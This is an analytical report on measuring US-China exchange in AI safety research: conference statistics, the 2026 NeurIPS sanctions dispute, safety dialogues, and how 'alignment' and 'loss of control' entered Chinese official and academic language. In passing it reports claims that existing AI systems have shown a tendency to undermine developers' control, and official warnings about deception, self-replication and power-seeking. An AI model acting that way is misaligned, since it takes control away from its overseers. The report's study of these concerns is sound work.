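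Silva's study can't show how many of these papers were Chinese or American, because titles and abstracts don't include authors' institutions. Roytburg and Miller's network study doesn't separate countries either. It also lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which held more than 8,600 papers by Silva's count, in the year when safety research grew most.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and that about 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. A researcher could still use their method, labeling safety authors by country instead, to find out whether the link between the United States and China also depends on a few people. If it does, one professor's retirement could remove much of the link, and a count of joint papers would not show that risk.

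The percentage of collaborations within each country would need to be compared with the percentage expected by chance. If 60% of authors worked in the United States and 40% in China, and they chose partners at random, 52% of collaborations (0.6² + 0.4²) would be within one country. Roytburg and Miller made this kind of comparison by shuffling the safety and ethics labels.

A single conference probably has too few joint US-China safety papers to show a trend. If safety papers made up 6.4% of NeurIPS 2025, as they did across all ten conferences, and were as likely to be joint as the other papers in WIRED's count, NeurIPS 2025 had about nine joint safety papers.

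### National shares at the conferences

The available Chinese and American shares cover all AI research, and they measure different things. The statistics site Paper Copilot gives these totals:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* | 5,920 | 5,521 |
| Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* | 5,251 | 11,395 |

These are probably counts of authors, since China's total for ICLR is more than twice the number of papers at the conference. A paper with six authors at Tsinghua would add six to the Chinese total. China's ICLR total almost certainly includes Hong Kong. Hong Kong isn't listed among the leading countries, even though two of its universities have 869 entries between them in the list of institutions, more than all of Singapore.

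These counts do not establish that China went from slightly behind the United States to twice its size in nine months. Google heads the list of institutions for ICML with 543 entries but is missing from the top eight for ICLR, where 387 entries were enough for a place. Google may have published less at ICLR, or the site may have recorded affiliations differently. In *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, the blogger jmsallan counted papers instead of authors, kept Hong Kong separate from China, and found the United States first and China second.

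Another figure for ICLR 2026 spread widely on social media. According to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions and Hong Kong for 7.7%. These percentages cover only the top 50, but some users added them and concluded that China had produced over half of all the papers. If the top 50 had produced 60% of the papers, the combined 51.7% would be about 31% of all the papers, and the Chinese share of the other 40% would be unknown.

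City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites data from The Economist that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. That half includes many who now work at American universities and companies, so it can't be used as the Chinese share of the papers.

### People in the same room

ICLR publishes the number of participants from each country with more than 200. The 2025 figures come from ICLR (2025).

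| | 2025, Singapore | 2026, Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 11,039 | 9,954 |
| From the United States | 2,172 (20%) | 2,375 (24%) |
| From China | 1,946 (18%) | 1,804 (18%) |
| Online, from all countries | 604 (5%) | 2,900 (29%) |

China's share of participants stayed at 18%, but far fewer Chinese researchers may have attended in person in 2026. ICLR doesn't say which countries its online participants came from. Only 604 people took part online in 2025, so at least 1,342 of the 1,946 Chinese participants must have been in Singapore. In 2026, online participants outnumbered Chinese participants, so everyone from China could in principle have taken part online. That is very unlikely, but the 18% share is still weak evidence of how much personal contact there was.

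A country can also have more papers at a conference than another country but fewer participants. For ICLR 2026, Paper Copilot lists more than twice as many entries for China as for the United States, but 24% fewer people took part from China than from the United States. Counting Hong Kong separately doesn't explain the gap. Hong Kong had 207 participants in 2025 and was not on the list in 2026, so adding it would bring China to about 2,000 at most. Many Chinese papers probably had one author in Rio or none.

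ICML reports 20,456 in-person attendees at its 2026 conference in Seoul but doesn't break them down by country. Two safety researchers could easily attend a conference that large without meeting.

Workshop organisers are a better group to count because they have to agree on a topic, speakers and a programme. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops and limited each to eight organisers. An analyst could identify the safety workshops and count how many have organisers at both American and Chinese institutions.

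### Visas and second sites

No public figures appear to show how many Chinese researchers applied for a visa to attend these conferences and failed to get one. Attendance totals don't show whether a researcher was absent because a visa never came, because they couldn't afford the flight, or because they weren't interested.

A conference could find out how visas affect attendance by asking, for each accepted paper, whether any author applied for a visa and what happened. It should record late visas as well as refusals, since a visa that arrives after the conference is useless. It should also ask whether anyone decided not to apply because they expected a refusal.

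Extra sites are one way around the problem. In 2025, NeurIPS had about 24,500 registrations for San Diego and 463 for its second site in Mexico City, which was less than 2% of the in-person total (NeurIPS, 2025). The 2026 conference has a main site in Sydney from 6 to 12 December and satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. Sokolov and Kogan write that the new format is meant to make the conference more accessible to researchers worldwide, and expect about 35,000 people.

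A researcher who can't enter the United States can now present in Sydney or Paris. But the colleagues they would most like to meet may be in Atlanta that week. The workshops are also divided, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Splitting a conference can therefore bring in more Chinese researchers and still reduce contact between the two countries, as these invented numbers show:

| | Americans | Chinese | Possible US–China pairs |
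|---|---|---|---|
| One site in the United States | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Atlanta | 700 | 100 | 70,000 |
| Sydney | 300 | 900 | 270,000 |
| Atlanta and Sydney together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 340,000 |

Chinese attendance doubles, but the number of pairs who could meet falls by about a third. Determining whether the 2026 format brought the two communities together requires attendance figures by country at each site.

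### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026, NeurIPS appeared to bar a number of Chinese institutions from submitting papers. Caixin Global (2026) names Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected. The dispute developed within five days:

- **23 March:** NeurIPS released its handbook for authors, which tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions. The Transmitter reports that it linked to a US Treasury search tool covering more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow.
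- **25 March:** The China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and stop providing academic services to it. The text in Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) also includes a threat to remove NeurIPS from the federation's list of recommended conferences if it did not promptly correct its mistake.
- **26 March:** The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.
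- **27 March:** CAST stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the funds to other conferences.

NeurIPS reversed the apparent ban four days after it emerged, according to The Wire China (2026). In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It changed the link and clarified the text but kept a sanctions rule, which it said was consistent with its past policy and that of other international conferences. The Wire China says the list NeurIPS had meant to apply is aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

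CAST did not withdraw its measures after the apology. The Wire China reports that CAST will not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as academic achievements when it assesses scientists' work, but CAST's *Statement* (2026) is narrower. It bars researchers from using the papers as representative achievements when they apply for CAST's own projects. CAST still recognises a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society has evaluated it, and the statement sets no rule for university hiring or promotion.

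The conference accepted 49% more papers in 2026 than in 2025 despite the dispute, but Chinese participation could still have fallen. NeurIPS submissions had already more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A good test would compare the Chinese share of submissions before and after March 2026, and check whether the share at ICML and ICLR changed in the same way. Submissions are a better measure than accepted papers because a boycott affects what people send in.

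Counts also need to include reviewers and organisers. Caixin Global reports that Jiang Nan, an associate professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for NeurIPS for the first time since 2020, so the reaction extended beyond people working in China. But the 2026 organising committee includes Yisen Wang of Peking University as a tutorial chair.

American sanctions may affect joint work more than publication in the same proceedings. According to Caixin Global, the Treasury clarified in 2004 that Americans may do ordinary peer review and copyediting of a sanctioned party's work, but that substantially rewriting or co-authoring it could be a prohibited service.

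### Dialogues and forums

Smaller expert meetings are easier to connect with safety research, because people attend them to discuss safety. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, led by senior computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the fourth, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. It ended with a statement, the Shanghai Consensus, that called for safety assurances from developers, investment in systems that are safe by design, and red lines whose observance others could verify.

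Signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan, Dan Hendrycks of the US-based Center for AI Safety, scientists from Shanghai AI Lab, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun. A signature shows that someone publicly supported the text, but not that they wrote any of it or changed their research afterwards.

Comparing successive statements can show how the participants' shared position changes. Concordia AI found that much of the Shanghai Consensus repeated earlier statements. But the earlier statements had mostly described the dangers as future ones, while the Shanghai Consensus said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control.

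The World AI Conference in Shanghai hosts a larger set of safety events. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, among more than 100 smaller forums. In 2025, CnAISDA organised the first main session on safety, a change that would not show up in a count that gives every session the same weight.

The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign guest speakers. The foreign share, about 28%, covers every subject at the conference and every foreign country. *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, describes one governance forum with more than 300 participants, also without a breakdown by nationality.

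The names of speakers on a programme are more informative than the label "foreign". Concordia AI lists Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan among the main voices at its 2026 safety forum. Nelson works at an American institute, but Bengio works in Canada. Concordia AI reported at the time that Bengio and Zhou also spoke at the 2024 forum. An analyst should therefore count both appearances and different people, since ten speakers who each attend five meetings make 50 appearances but are still a small group.

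Private meetings may matter more and leave less evidence. During the 2025 conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It followed Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Outsiders can tell from the list of hosts that American and Chinese institutions organised the workshop together, but not which researchers exchanged ideas.

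### Two texts with authors from several countries

More than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in roles so different that "contributor" is too broad a category.

| Role | Chinese participation | American participation |
|---|---|---|
| 33 listed writers | Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI | At least ten people at American institutions |
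| 24 senior advisers | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua | At least nine people at American institutions |
| Expert panel nominated by governments and international organisations | China is among the countries named | The United States is not among the countries named |
| 18 industry reviewers | None | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and others |

The report is good evidence that specialists from both countries reviewed the same account of the science, but weaker evidence that they had direct contact. Bengio leads it from Montreal and the British government's AI Security Institute helps run it, so a Chinese adviser and an American writer could both contribute without exchanging a message. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

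The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026. The paper's twelve authors include Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI and Chinese scholars such as Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation and discusses how to turn the aims of AI governance into specific claims that others can check. It then examines three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

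The paper is stronger evidence of joint work than a short signed statement, because twelve people had to agree on far more text. But it analyzes policy and possible technical methods, and doesn't show that American and Chinese laboratories are building or testing verification tools together. A publication database could miss it, because the Safe AI Forum released it on its own website and listed the authors without their institutions.

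### Whether meeting leads to joint work

The verification paper may have resulted from the dialogues. The Shanghai Consensus had called for verifiable red lines 16 months earlier, and the Safe AI Forum helps run the dialogues. But none of the twelve authors is among the signatories Concordia AI names. The dialogues may have drawn more attention to the subject, or the authors may have met some other way. Asking them when they first met and who proposed the paper would show more about the dialogues' role than any count of events.

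Joint work can also lead to invitations to the same meetings. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue all signed the Shanghai Consensus in 2025, but they had already written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* together in 2023. A high rate of joint work among participants would therefore be weak evidence that meetings lead to collaboration, unless the analyst removed pairs who had worked together before the meeting.

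Attending the same conference probably has only a small effect on joint work. AlShebli and colleagues found that scientists who have moved between the United States and China write joint papers far more often than similar scientists who have not moved, many of whom must also have attended international conferences. Living in the same country for years seems to lead to far more joint work than meeting for a few days, although a conference may help existing partners keep a project going.

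Researchers could use NeurIPS 2026 to measure the effect. Authors said where they preferred to present, the organisers assigned each paper to a site, and Sydney and Atlanta had waiting lists. A researcher with access to these records could compare authors who got a site with authors who wanted the same site but did not get it. This would be fairer than comparing people who travelled with people who stayed at home, because those who stayed at home may already have been less interested in working with foreigners.

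Suppose the records yield 10,000 pairs of safety researchers, one at an American institution and one at a Chinese institution, who have never written a paper together. Half of the pairs attend the same site and half attend different sites. If 15 of the same-site pairs and five of the different-site pairs publish a joint paper within two years, being in the same place may have produced about ten new partnerships. With numbers this small, chance could still explain part of the difference, so the study would need to combine several conferences or also count shared datasets, code and workshop proposals.

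Statistics would be of little use for a dialogue with 30 participants. The organisers could instead record beforehand which participants had already worked together, then ask everyone a year later about new projects and how those projects began. They should ask the same questions of people who accepted an invitation but had to cancel. None of this would require anyone to reveal what was said in the room.

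## Following alignment ideas into Chinese-language discussion

People in China can learn about alignment without meeting an American researcher or reading an English paper, because there are books, articles and speeches about it in Chinese. Translators usually have to find a new name for an imported idea, so tracing one starts with the words:

1. List the Chinese words that writers use for the English term, including translations that never caught on.
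2. Search for each word in books, research papers, the press and official documents, and note the earliest dated use in each.
3. Read the surrounding passage, since the same word may also have an ordinary meaning.
4. Record who translated the text, who published it and whether the translation is complete.
5. Look for a connection between one use and the next, such as a citation, a shared author or a distinctive phrase.

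The second step can't prove that a use was the first, because an older text may turn up later. It also favours printed books over web posts, because people can edit or delete posts.

A word search will miss discussions that began before the word was common. In *The Bostrom of China*, from an early issue of ChinAI, Ding translated a long essay on superintelligence by the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang. The title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made many Western readers take the subject seriously.

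### *Duiqi* and its competitors

The usual Chinese word for "alignment" is *duiqi* (对齐), which ordinarily means lining things up, such as text on a page. An early example of its use for AI is the section heading "技术AI对齐" ("technical AI alignment") in a Chinese version of an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, an English digest of research papers and forum posts. The issue covers material from February 2019, but the Chinese file has no date, so the translation could be later.

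The translator got *duiqi* right but made mistakes that are typical of unedited machine translation:

| English phrase | Chinese version | What the Chinese means |
|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn (an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel) | 诡计转弯 | A trick going round a corner |
| Trolley problem | 手推车问题 | Handcart problem |
| General intelligences | 一般情报 | General intelligence, in the sense of spies' reports |
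| Safety and security | 安全性和安全性 | Safety and safety |

The last English phrase is inferred from the Chinese, but no other original wording seems likely. Since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", the translation repeats the word.

Writers also use several longer terms in place of plain *duiqi*. Many say *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), "value alignment". A 2025 psychology article, *由“心”及“智”*, uses *jiazhiguan duiqi* (价值观对齐), which is closer to "alignment of value systems". The Chinese title of Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* uses *renji duiqi* (人机对齐), "human–machine alignment".

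These differences affect what a search finds, because "value alignment" can also refer to whose values a model reflects. Hu and Yan (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 write 720 commentaries on 120 major news stories. They found that ERNIE Bot better reflected the values China officially promotes. A search for "value alignment" would return this study, although it examines political outlook rather than whether people can control a powerful system.

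The same word can also refer to the problem that worries Western alignment researchers. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, the AI scientist Zeng Yi said the real long-term challenge was aligning superintelligence with human expectations. Zeng thought RLHF would probably not work on such a system. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presented the interview to English-language readers on 12 February.

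*Duiqi* had appeared in official documents by 2025. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national standards committee TC260, lists value alignment as part of trustworthy AI, alongside technical safeguards and shared governance. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, quotes the passage.

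The glossary also shows why a search should use the Chinese text. Its English half uses the term "objective-function misalignment", but the Chinese half has *shipei* (失配), an engineering word for a mismatch. Anyone counting "misalignment" in the English half would record a use of alignment vocabulary that isn't in the original.

### Books, lectures and a survey

Books were among the first ways alignment ideas entered Chinese-language discussion. Chinese publishers released Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2020 and Christian's *The Alignment Problem* in 2023. Some readers left better evidence of the books' influence on research than sales figures would provide.

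In about 2022, jskatt posted *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss AI risk. A research analyst at Concordia AI replied that Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advise the Chinese government on AI strategy, had written an article with colleagues in 2021 about the risks of human-level AI. They drew on *Superintelligence* to summarize possible approaches to alignment, cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known American technical paper, and recommended that China study the foreign debate.

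Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, then chair of the Beijing laboratory BAAI, also endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*. Zhang discussed the book with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference. This is slight evidence, but unlike sales figures, it connects the book to named people with access to officials.

Concordia AI had just finished what its analyst called the first lecture series on alignment in China. The speakers included Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF; Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter; and Christian. Concordia AI translated several alignment texts to advertise the series. Another person in the discussion thought translating an introductory course should be a higher priority, because Chinese speakers who became interested in alignment had few structured ways to learn about it.

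Peking University researchers later produced something closer to teaching material. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the field in English. In July 2024, four of its 24 authors presented a 21-page Chinese survey, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), at China's national conference on computational linguistics. This version, which used *duiqi* in its title, gave students an account of the field from people who work in it.

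WeChat is much faster for new publications. It is China's main messaging app, and organisations also use it to publish articles. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarised the report for Fudan University's WeChat readers the month it came out. WeChat shows how many times people have opened an article, up to 100,000. This helps compare articles from the same account, but it doesn't show whether the readers were researchers or whether they read past the first paragraph.

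### What translators choose

The Chinese abstract of the Peking University survey keeps the most alarming claim in the English abstract, a 2023 statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It does drop a smaller phrase. The English abstract refers to "potential large-scale risks" from misaligned systems, while the Chinese says only that the risks of failed alignment are growing.

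The choice of which texts to translate probably matters more than changes like this. In May 2026, a Chinese university journal published a translation of an essay by Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin. Cugurullo argues from a Marxist standpoint that AI isn't escaping human control, and that the real problem is the few powerful interests that control it. The translator was a doctoral student at a school of Marxism. A reader who first came across "value alignment" and "loss of control" in this translation would learn the terms along with an argument against taking them at face value.

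Political caution also affects the choice. According to Cognitive Revolution, a Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety told Labenz that colleagues did not read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to superintelligence, because it was "too political". AI Frontiers found that other translators keep an essay but soften its passages on US–China rivalry.

A researcher could measure this selection by listing 50 widely read English texts on alignment and checking which ones have Chinese versions. Suppose 20 discuss US–China rivalry and four of those (20%) have been translated, compared with 15 of the other 30 (50%). To find out whether rivalry was the reason, the researcher would also have to compare texts of similar length and difficulty, since policy essays and technical papers attract different translators.

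### When the same people carry ideas and count them

Concordia AI (安远AI), which Brian Tse founded and runs, comes up in most of this history. It was operating by early 2022, when it was also known as Concordia Consulting. The introduction to a 2024 Carnegie Council interview with its leaders describes it as independent but doesn't give its staff numbers or funding sources, which readers would want to know before relying on its figures.

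Concordia AI does much more than translate. In July 2024, it held a forum on frontier safety at the World AI Conference, with speakers including Gao Wen and Zeng Yi. In July 2026, it published its annual report with an interactive website, launched a new version of its platform for monitoring risks from frontier models, and held another forum.

Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, a senior member of staff, co-wrote the English alignment survey, so Concordia AI helped produce one of the most important texts in the field whose growth it reports. Gao, who co-wrote the 2021 article and spoke at the 2024 forum, also worked on the survey as a co-author. If a small group translates the ideas, organises the events, writes with the researchers and then counts the results, its figures could make the movement look larger or more independent than it is.

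Concordia AI also wants to change how people see China's approach to AI risk. In the Carnegie Council interview, Ng objected to commentators who present AI as a contest in which China won't act to reduce the risks. Ng may well be right, but this aim gives the organisation a reason to look harder for evidence that China is acting than for evidence that it isn't.

The best safeguard is that outsiders can check Concordia AI's work. It publishes its rules for including papers, and its website lets readers browse the papers and research groups in the database. It also publishes unwelcome results. In May 2026, it reported that safety against loss of control had stagnated while protection against misuse was improving. This is some evidence that its work is not simply promotional, although bad news about risk can also help an organisation that promotes safety.

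An independent list of papers would be a stronger check. Suppose Concordia AI finds 60 Chinese safety papers in a month, and a second team, using the same rules but its own search, finds 40. If 30 papers are on both lists, Concordia AI has found three-quarters of the second team's papers. Its own 60 would then be about three-quarters of the real total, making that total about 80. The estimated total would be too low if both teams tended to find the same well-known papers.

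A simpler safeguard is for readers to trace each figure to its source. EconoTimes and Cognitive Revolution both describe rapid growth in Chinese safety research, but both rely on Concordia AI's data, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

Alignment ideas also reached China in other ways. Zhao's essay, the article by Huang and Gao, and the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible* all appeared before Concordia AI's lecture series.

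### "Loss of control" in official texts

The Chinese for "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控), an everyday word that can describe a car, a fire or a crowd, so finding it in a text is much weaker evidence of foreign influence than finding *duiqi*. The related phrase "always under human control" is easier to trace because officials repeat it almost word for word. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, believes it first appeared in a 2021 ethics document by a government advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

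| Date | Text | What it says about control |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's advisory committee | AI should always be under human control |
| 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced | The same phrase |
| February 2024 | Technical document from TC260 | Developers should watch for deception, self-replication and self-modification |
| Later in 2024 | First AI Safety Governance Framework | AI might become uncontrollable in future |
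| April 2025 | Xi at a Politburo study session | AI needs monitoring, early warnings and emergency response |
| 2025 | Second version of the framework | AI might seek power and compete with people for control |
| January 2026 | Xi at another study session | Future technologies in general could get out of control |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Measures against loss of control must improve as AI advances |

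According to Ng, the first draft of a national standard based on the February 2024 document left out the long-term risks when it appeared that May. The framework released later that year included them again.

The April 2025 session gives rare evidence of how experts' language may reach the leadership. ChinaTalk noted that the official summary resembled documents that China's new AI safety body had circulated at the Paris AI summit two months earlier. According to CSET's (2025) translation, the leaders also heard a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The documents or the lecture could have influenced the summary's wording, or officials could have drafted it from other material. Xi used the same sequence of monitoring, early warning and emergency response again in July 2026.

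### What Xi meant in July 2026

Xi's speech on 17 July 2026 contained his first known AI-specific warning about loss of control, according to Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*. People who study China disagree about what he was warning against.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American nonprofit that considers loss of human control the central danger of advanced AI, says that Xi warned of this danger. Others suspect that the Party is mainly worried about social disorder and its own control of information. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on content and information security, and predicts that proposals about loss of control will make little progress with them. These findings support the suspicion, although the report doesn't interpret Xi's warning itself.

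In official usage, control of AI has several meanings. Sheehan points out that "controllable" AI meant something like national control over the technology in the 2010s, that the fear of humans losing control became explicit in the early 2020s, and that officials now also use the term for industrial systems that go wrong. The second version of the framework uses *shikong* both for an AI that seeks power and for extremists gaining knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, although in the second case the AI may be doing exactly what its user asked.

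Party publications have broadened the meaning of "human control" further. Two days before the speech, the Party journal *Qiushi* published *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, an essay about people who stop thinking for themselves and defer to algorithms. It never uses the word *shikong*. A week after the speech, the overseas edition of *People's Daily* published an article by Wang Meihua about students who let AI do their homework, which took up one of Xi's questions on technology and ethics.

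The speech fits MIRI's reading better than the one about social disorder. Xi listed preventing the misuse of AI and keeping AI under human control as separate aims in the same sentence, so he probably didn't mean the same thing by both. He connected loss of control to the speed of AI's development and did not mention public order or online content. But he was speaking to a foreign audience, and domestic regulators may apply his words differently. Labenz reached a similar view, calling the social-control reading incomplete but not wrong.

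Even if Xi meant that AI might escape human control, he may not have been thinking of the mechanism alignment researchers worry about, in which training gives a system goals its developers didn't intend. Arcesati thinks the speech leaves this unclear.

Two glossaries show how far apart the definitions can be. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Tsinghua centre have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. At a meeting in February 2025, each side proposed 20 terms, and the two sides separately defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both sides have since defined "loss of control". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024, since updated) applies the term to cases where people can't direct or oversee a system, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication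 as possible causes.

The Tsinghua glossary says that Chinese writing has no settled definition of "loss of control". It proposes that an AI is out of control if people can't effectively supervise it or intervene, or if it doesn't work towards the goals people intended. Read literally, the second condition would cover a warehouse robot that keeps delivering boxes to the wrong shelf, even if anyone could switch it off. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree to "prevent loss of control" while having very different incidents in mind.

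Later documents will be better evidence than further study of Xi's sentence. If regulators start requiring tests of whether a model resists shutdown or copies itself, they are treating the danger as AI escaping control, but not if their new rules deal only with banned content. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss-of-control risks, which is an early sign of the first approach. However, Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mostly about content.

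### The speech in two languages

Many of those who argue about Xi's (2026) speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, work from the official English translation. The Yunnan provincial government's website publishes it beside the Chinese, so anyone can compare the two.

| Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障? | How is safety (or security) to be guaranteed? | "How to ensure security" |
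| 坚持发展和安全并重 | Gives equal weight to development and safety | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | Safe, reliable and controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |
| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | The more precisely the degree of regulation must be judged | "make its oversight and governance precise and effective" |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | The more promptly measures against loss of control must improve | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

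The second row has the largest change. In Chinese, Xi said that development and safety matter equally, which is a standard Party position. The English version leaves out the comparison and makes him sound more concerned with safety than he was. Even Sheehan, who reads Chinese, mistakenly gives the phrase in his note as "equal emphasis on safety and security", next to Chinese characters that mean "development and safety".

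The last two rows go the other way. The Chinese sentence has the form "the faster the technology develops, the more promptly measures must improve". The English keeps the reference to speed but doesn't say that faster development requires prompter improvement, so it sounds less urgent.

Quoting the translation involves further selection. MIRI's memo joins the start of the English passage to its end and omits the words about precise oversight. In Chinese, the omitted part is about judging the right degree of regulation, which could be a warning against too much as well as too little. A reader of the memo would not know that Xi had put this thought next to the one quoted.

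### Machine translation and AI summaries

AI translation has improved a great deal since someone translated "general intelligence" as if it meant spies' reports. Sinocism, an American newsletter about China, published a translation of Xi's speech by Anthropic's Claude, edited by people. In this version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System*, Xi asks how "safety" is to be guaranteed, where the official English has "security". Sheehan also used Claude to translate the sentence on loss of control more literally.

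The same tools work in the other direction. A student in Beijing can ask a chatbot for a Chinese summary of an American paper within minutes of its release, and at least one Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads such papers every day. These readers no longer need to wait for a volunteer or a newsletter. They may still rely on people to tell them which papers are worth reading, introduce them to the authors, or judge what is politically safe to publish.

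When readers use a chatbot to translate or summarize a paper privately, they leave almost nothing to measure, and nobody else can see what the chatbot left out. A decline in published translations could therefore mean that Chinese readers have lost interest in Western alignment research, or that they now read more of it through chatbots.

AI translation also weakens the evidence from vocabulary. When people did the translating, an unusual translation of a term could link a later article to a particular translator. If most readers now use a few chatbots that all translate "alignment" as *duiqi*, two writers can share the term without having read any of the same Chinese sources.

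Researchers could still test what the summaries omit by giving several Chinese and American models the same 20 English essays, asking each for a one-page summary in Chinese, and marking which main claims each summary includes. If the Chinese models left out 60% of the claims about US–China rivalry but only 30% of the technical ones, while the American models left out 30% of each, the Chinese models would be filtering the essays much as some human translators do.

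Reference lists can show how much people read without a published translation. A researcher could sample 200 references to English alignment texts in Chinese-language articles and check how many of those texts had a Chinese version when the articles came out. If only 20 did, the authors must have read most of the texts some other way, or cited them without reading them. The references would not show whether they read the English or used machine translation.

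## Asking the researchers: surveys and interviews

Asking Chinese authors is the simplest way to find out whether they read the American safety papers they cite, and how they interpret them. Researchers can also describe advice that never led to a joint paper and projects they decided not to start.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists for *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), a study of biomedical research. Several said they had become less willing to start projects with scientists in China. Jia and colleagues warn that their publication data may therefore understate the long-run effect, because a decision not to start a project affects publication counts only years later, if at all.

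No published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers in either country about their exchange with researchers in the other. The closest surveys covered the opinions of AI researchers or the fears of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States.

### AI researchers educated or working in China

The most detailed comparison of Chinese-educated and American-educated AI researchers comes from a 2019 survey. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents with a first degree from China rated the importance of reducing risks from US–China competition at 2.26, and those with a first degree from the United States rated it at 1.90, a difference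 that could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers should share. While 84% thought authors must always publish a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. The question did not distinguish between sharing at home and sharing with a rival country.

Most of the Chinese-educated respondents probably did not work in China. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports that 209 people in the same survey lived in the United States and 21 in China. Each person rated five of 13 issues, so only about eight people living in China would have rated US–China competition. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), another survey of AI researchers, 18% of respondents lived in Asia but 49% came from there. A survey of research exchange should ask both where respondents live and where they come from.

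O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reached many more people in China. In summer 2024 they invited 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses. About 8% of those who named a country worked in China, which is roughly 300 people, but the paper doesn't report their answers separately. The survey's overall response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it, while 5.3% of those invited finished.

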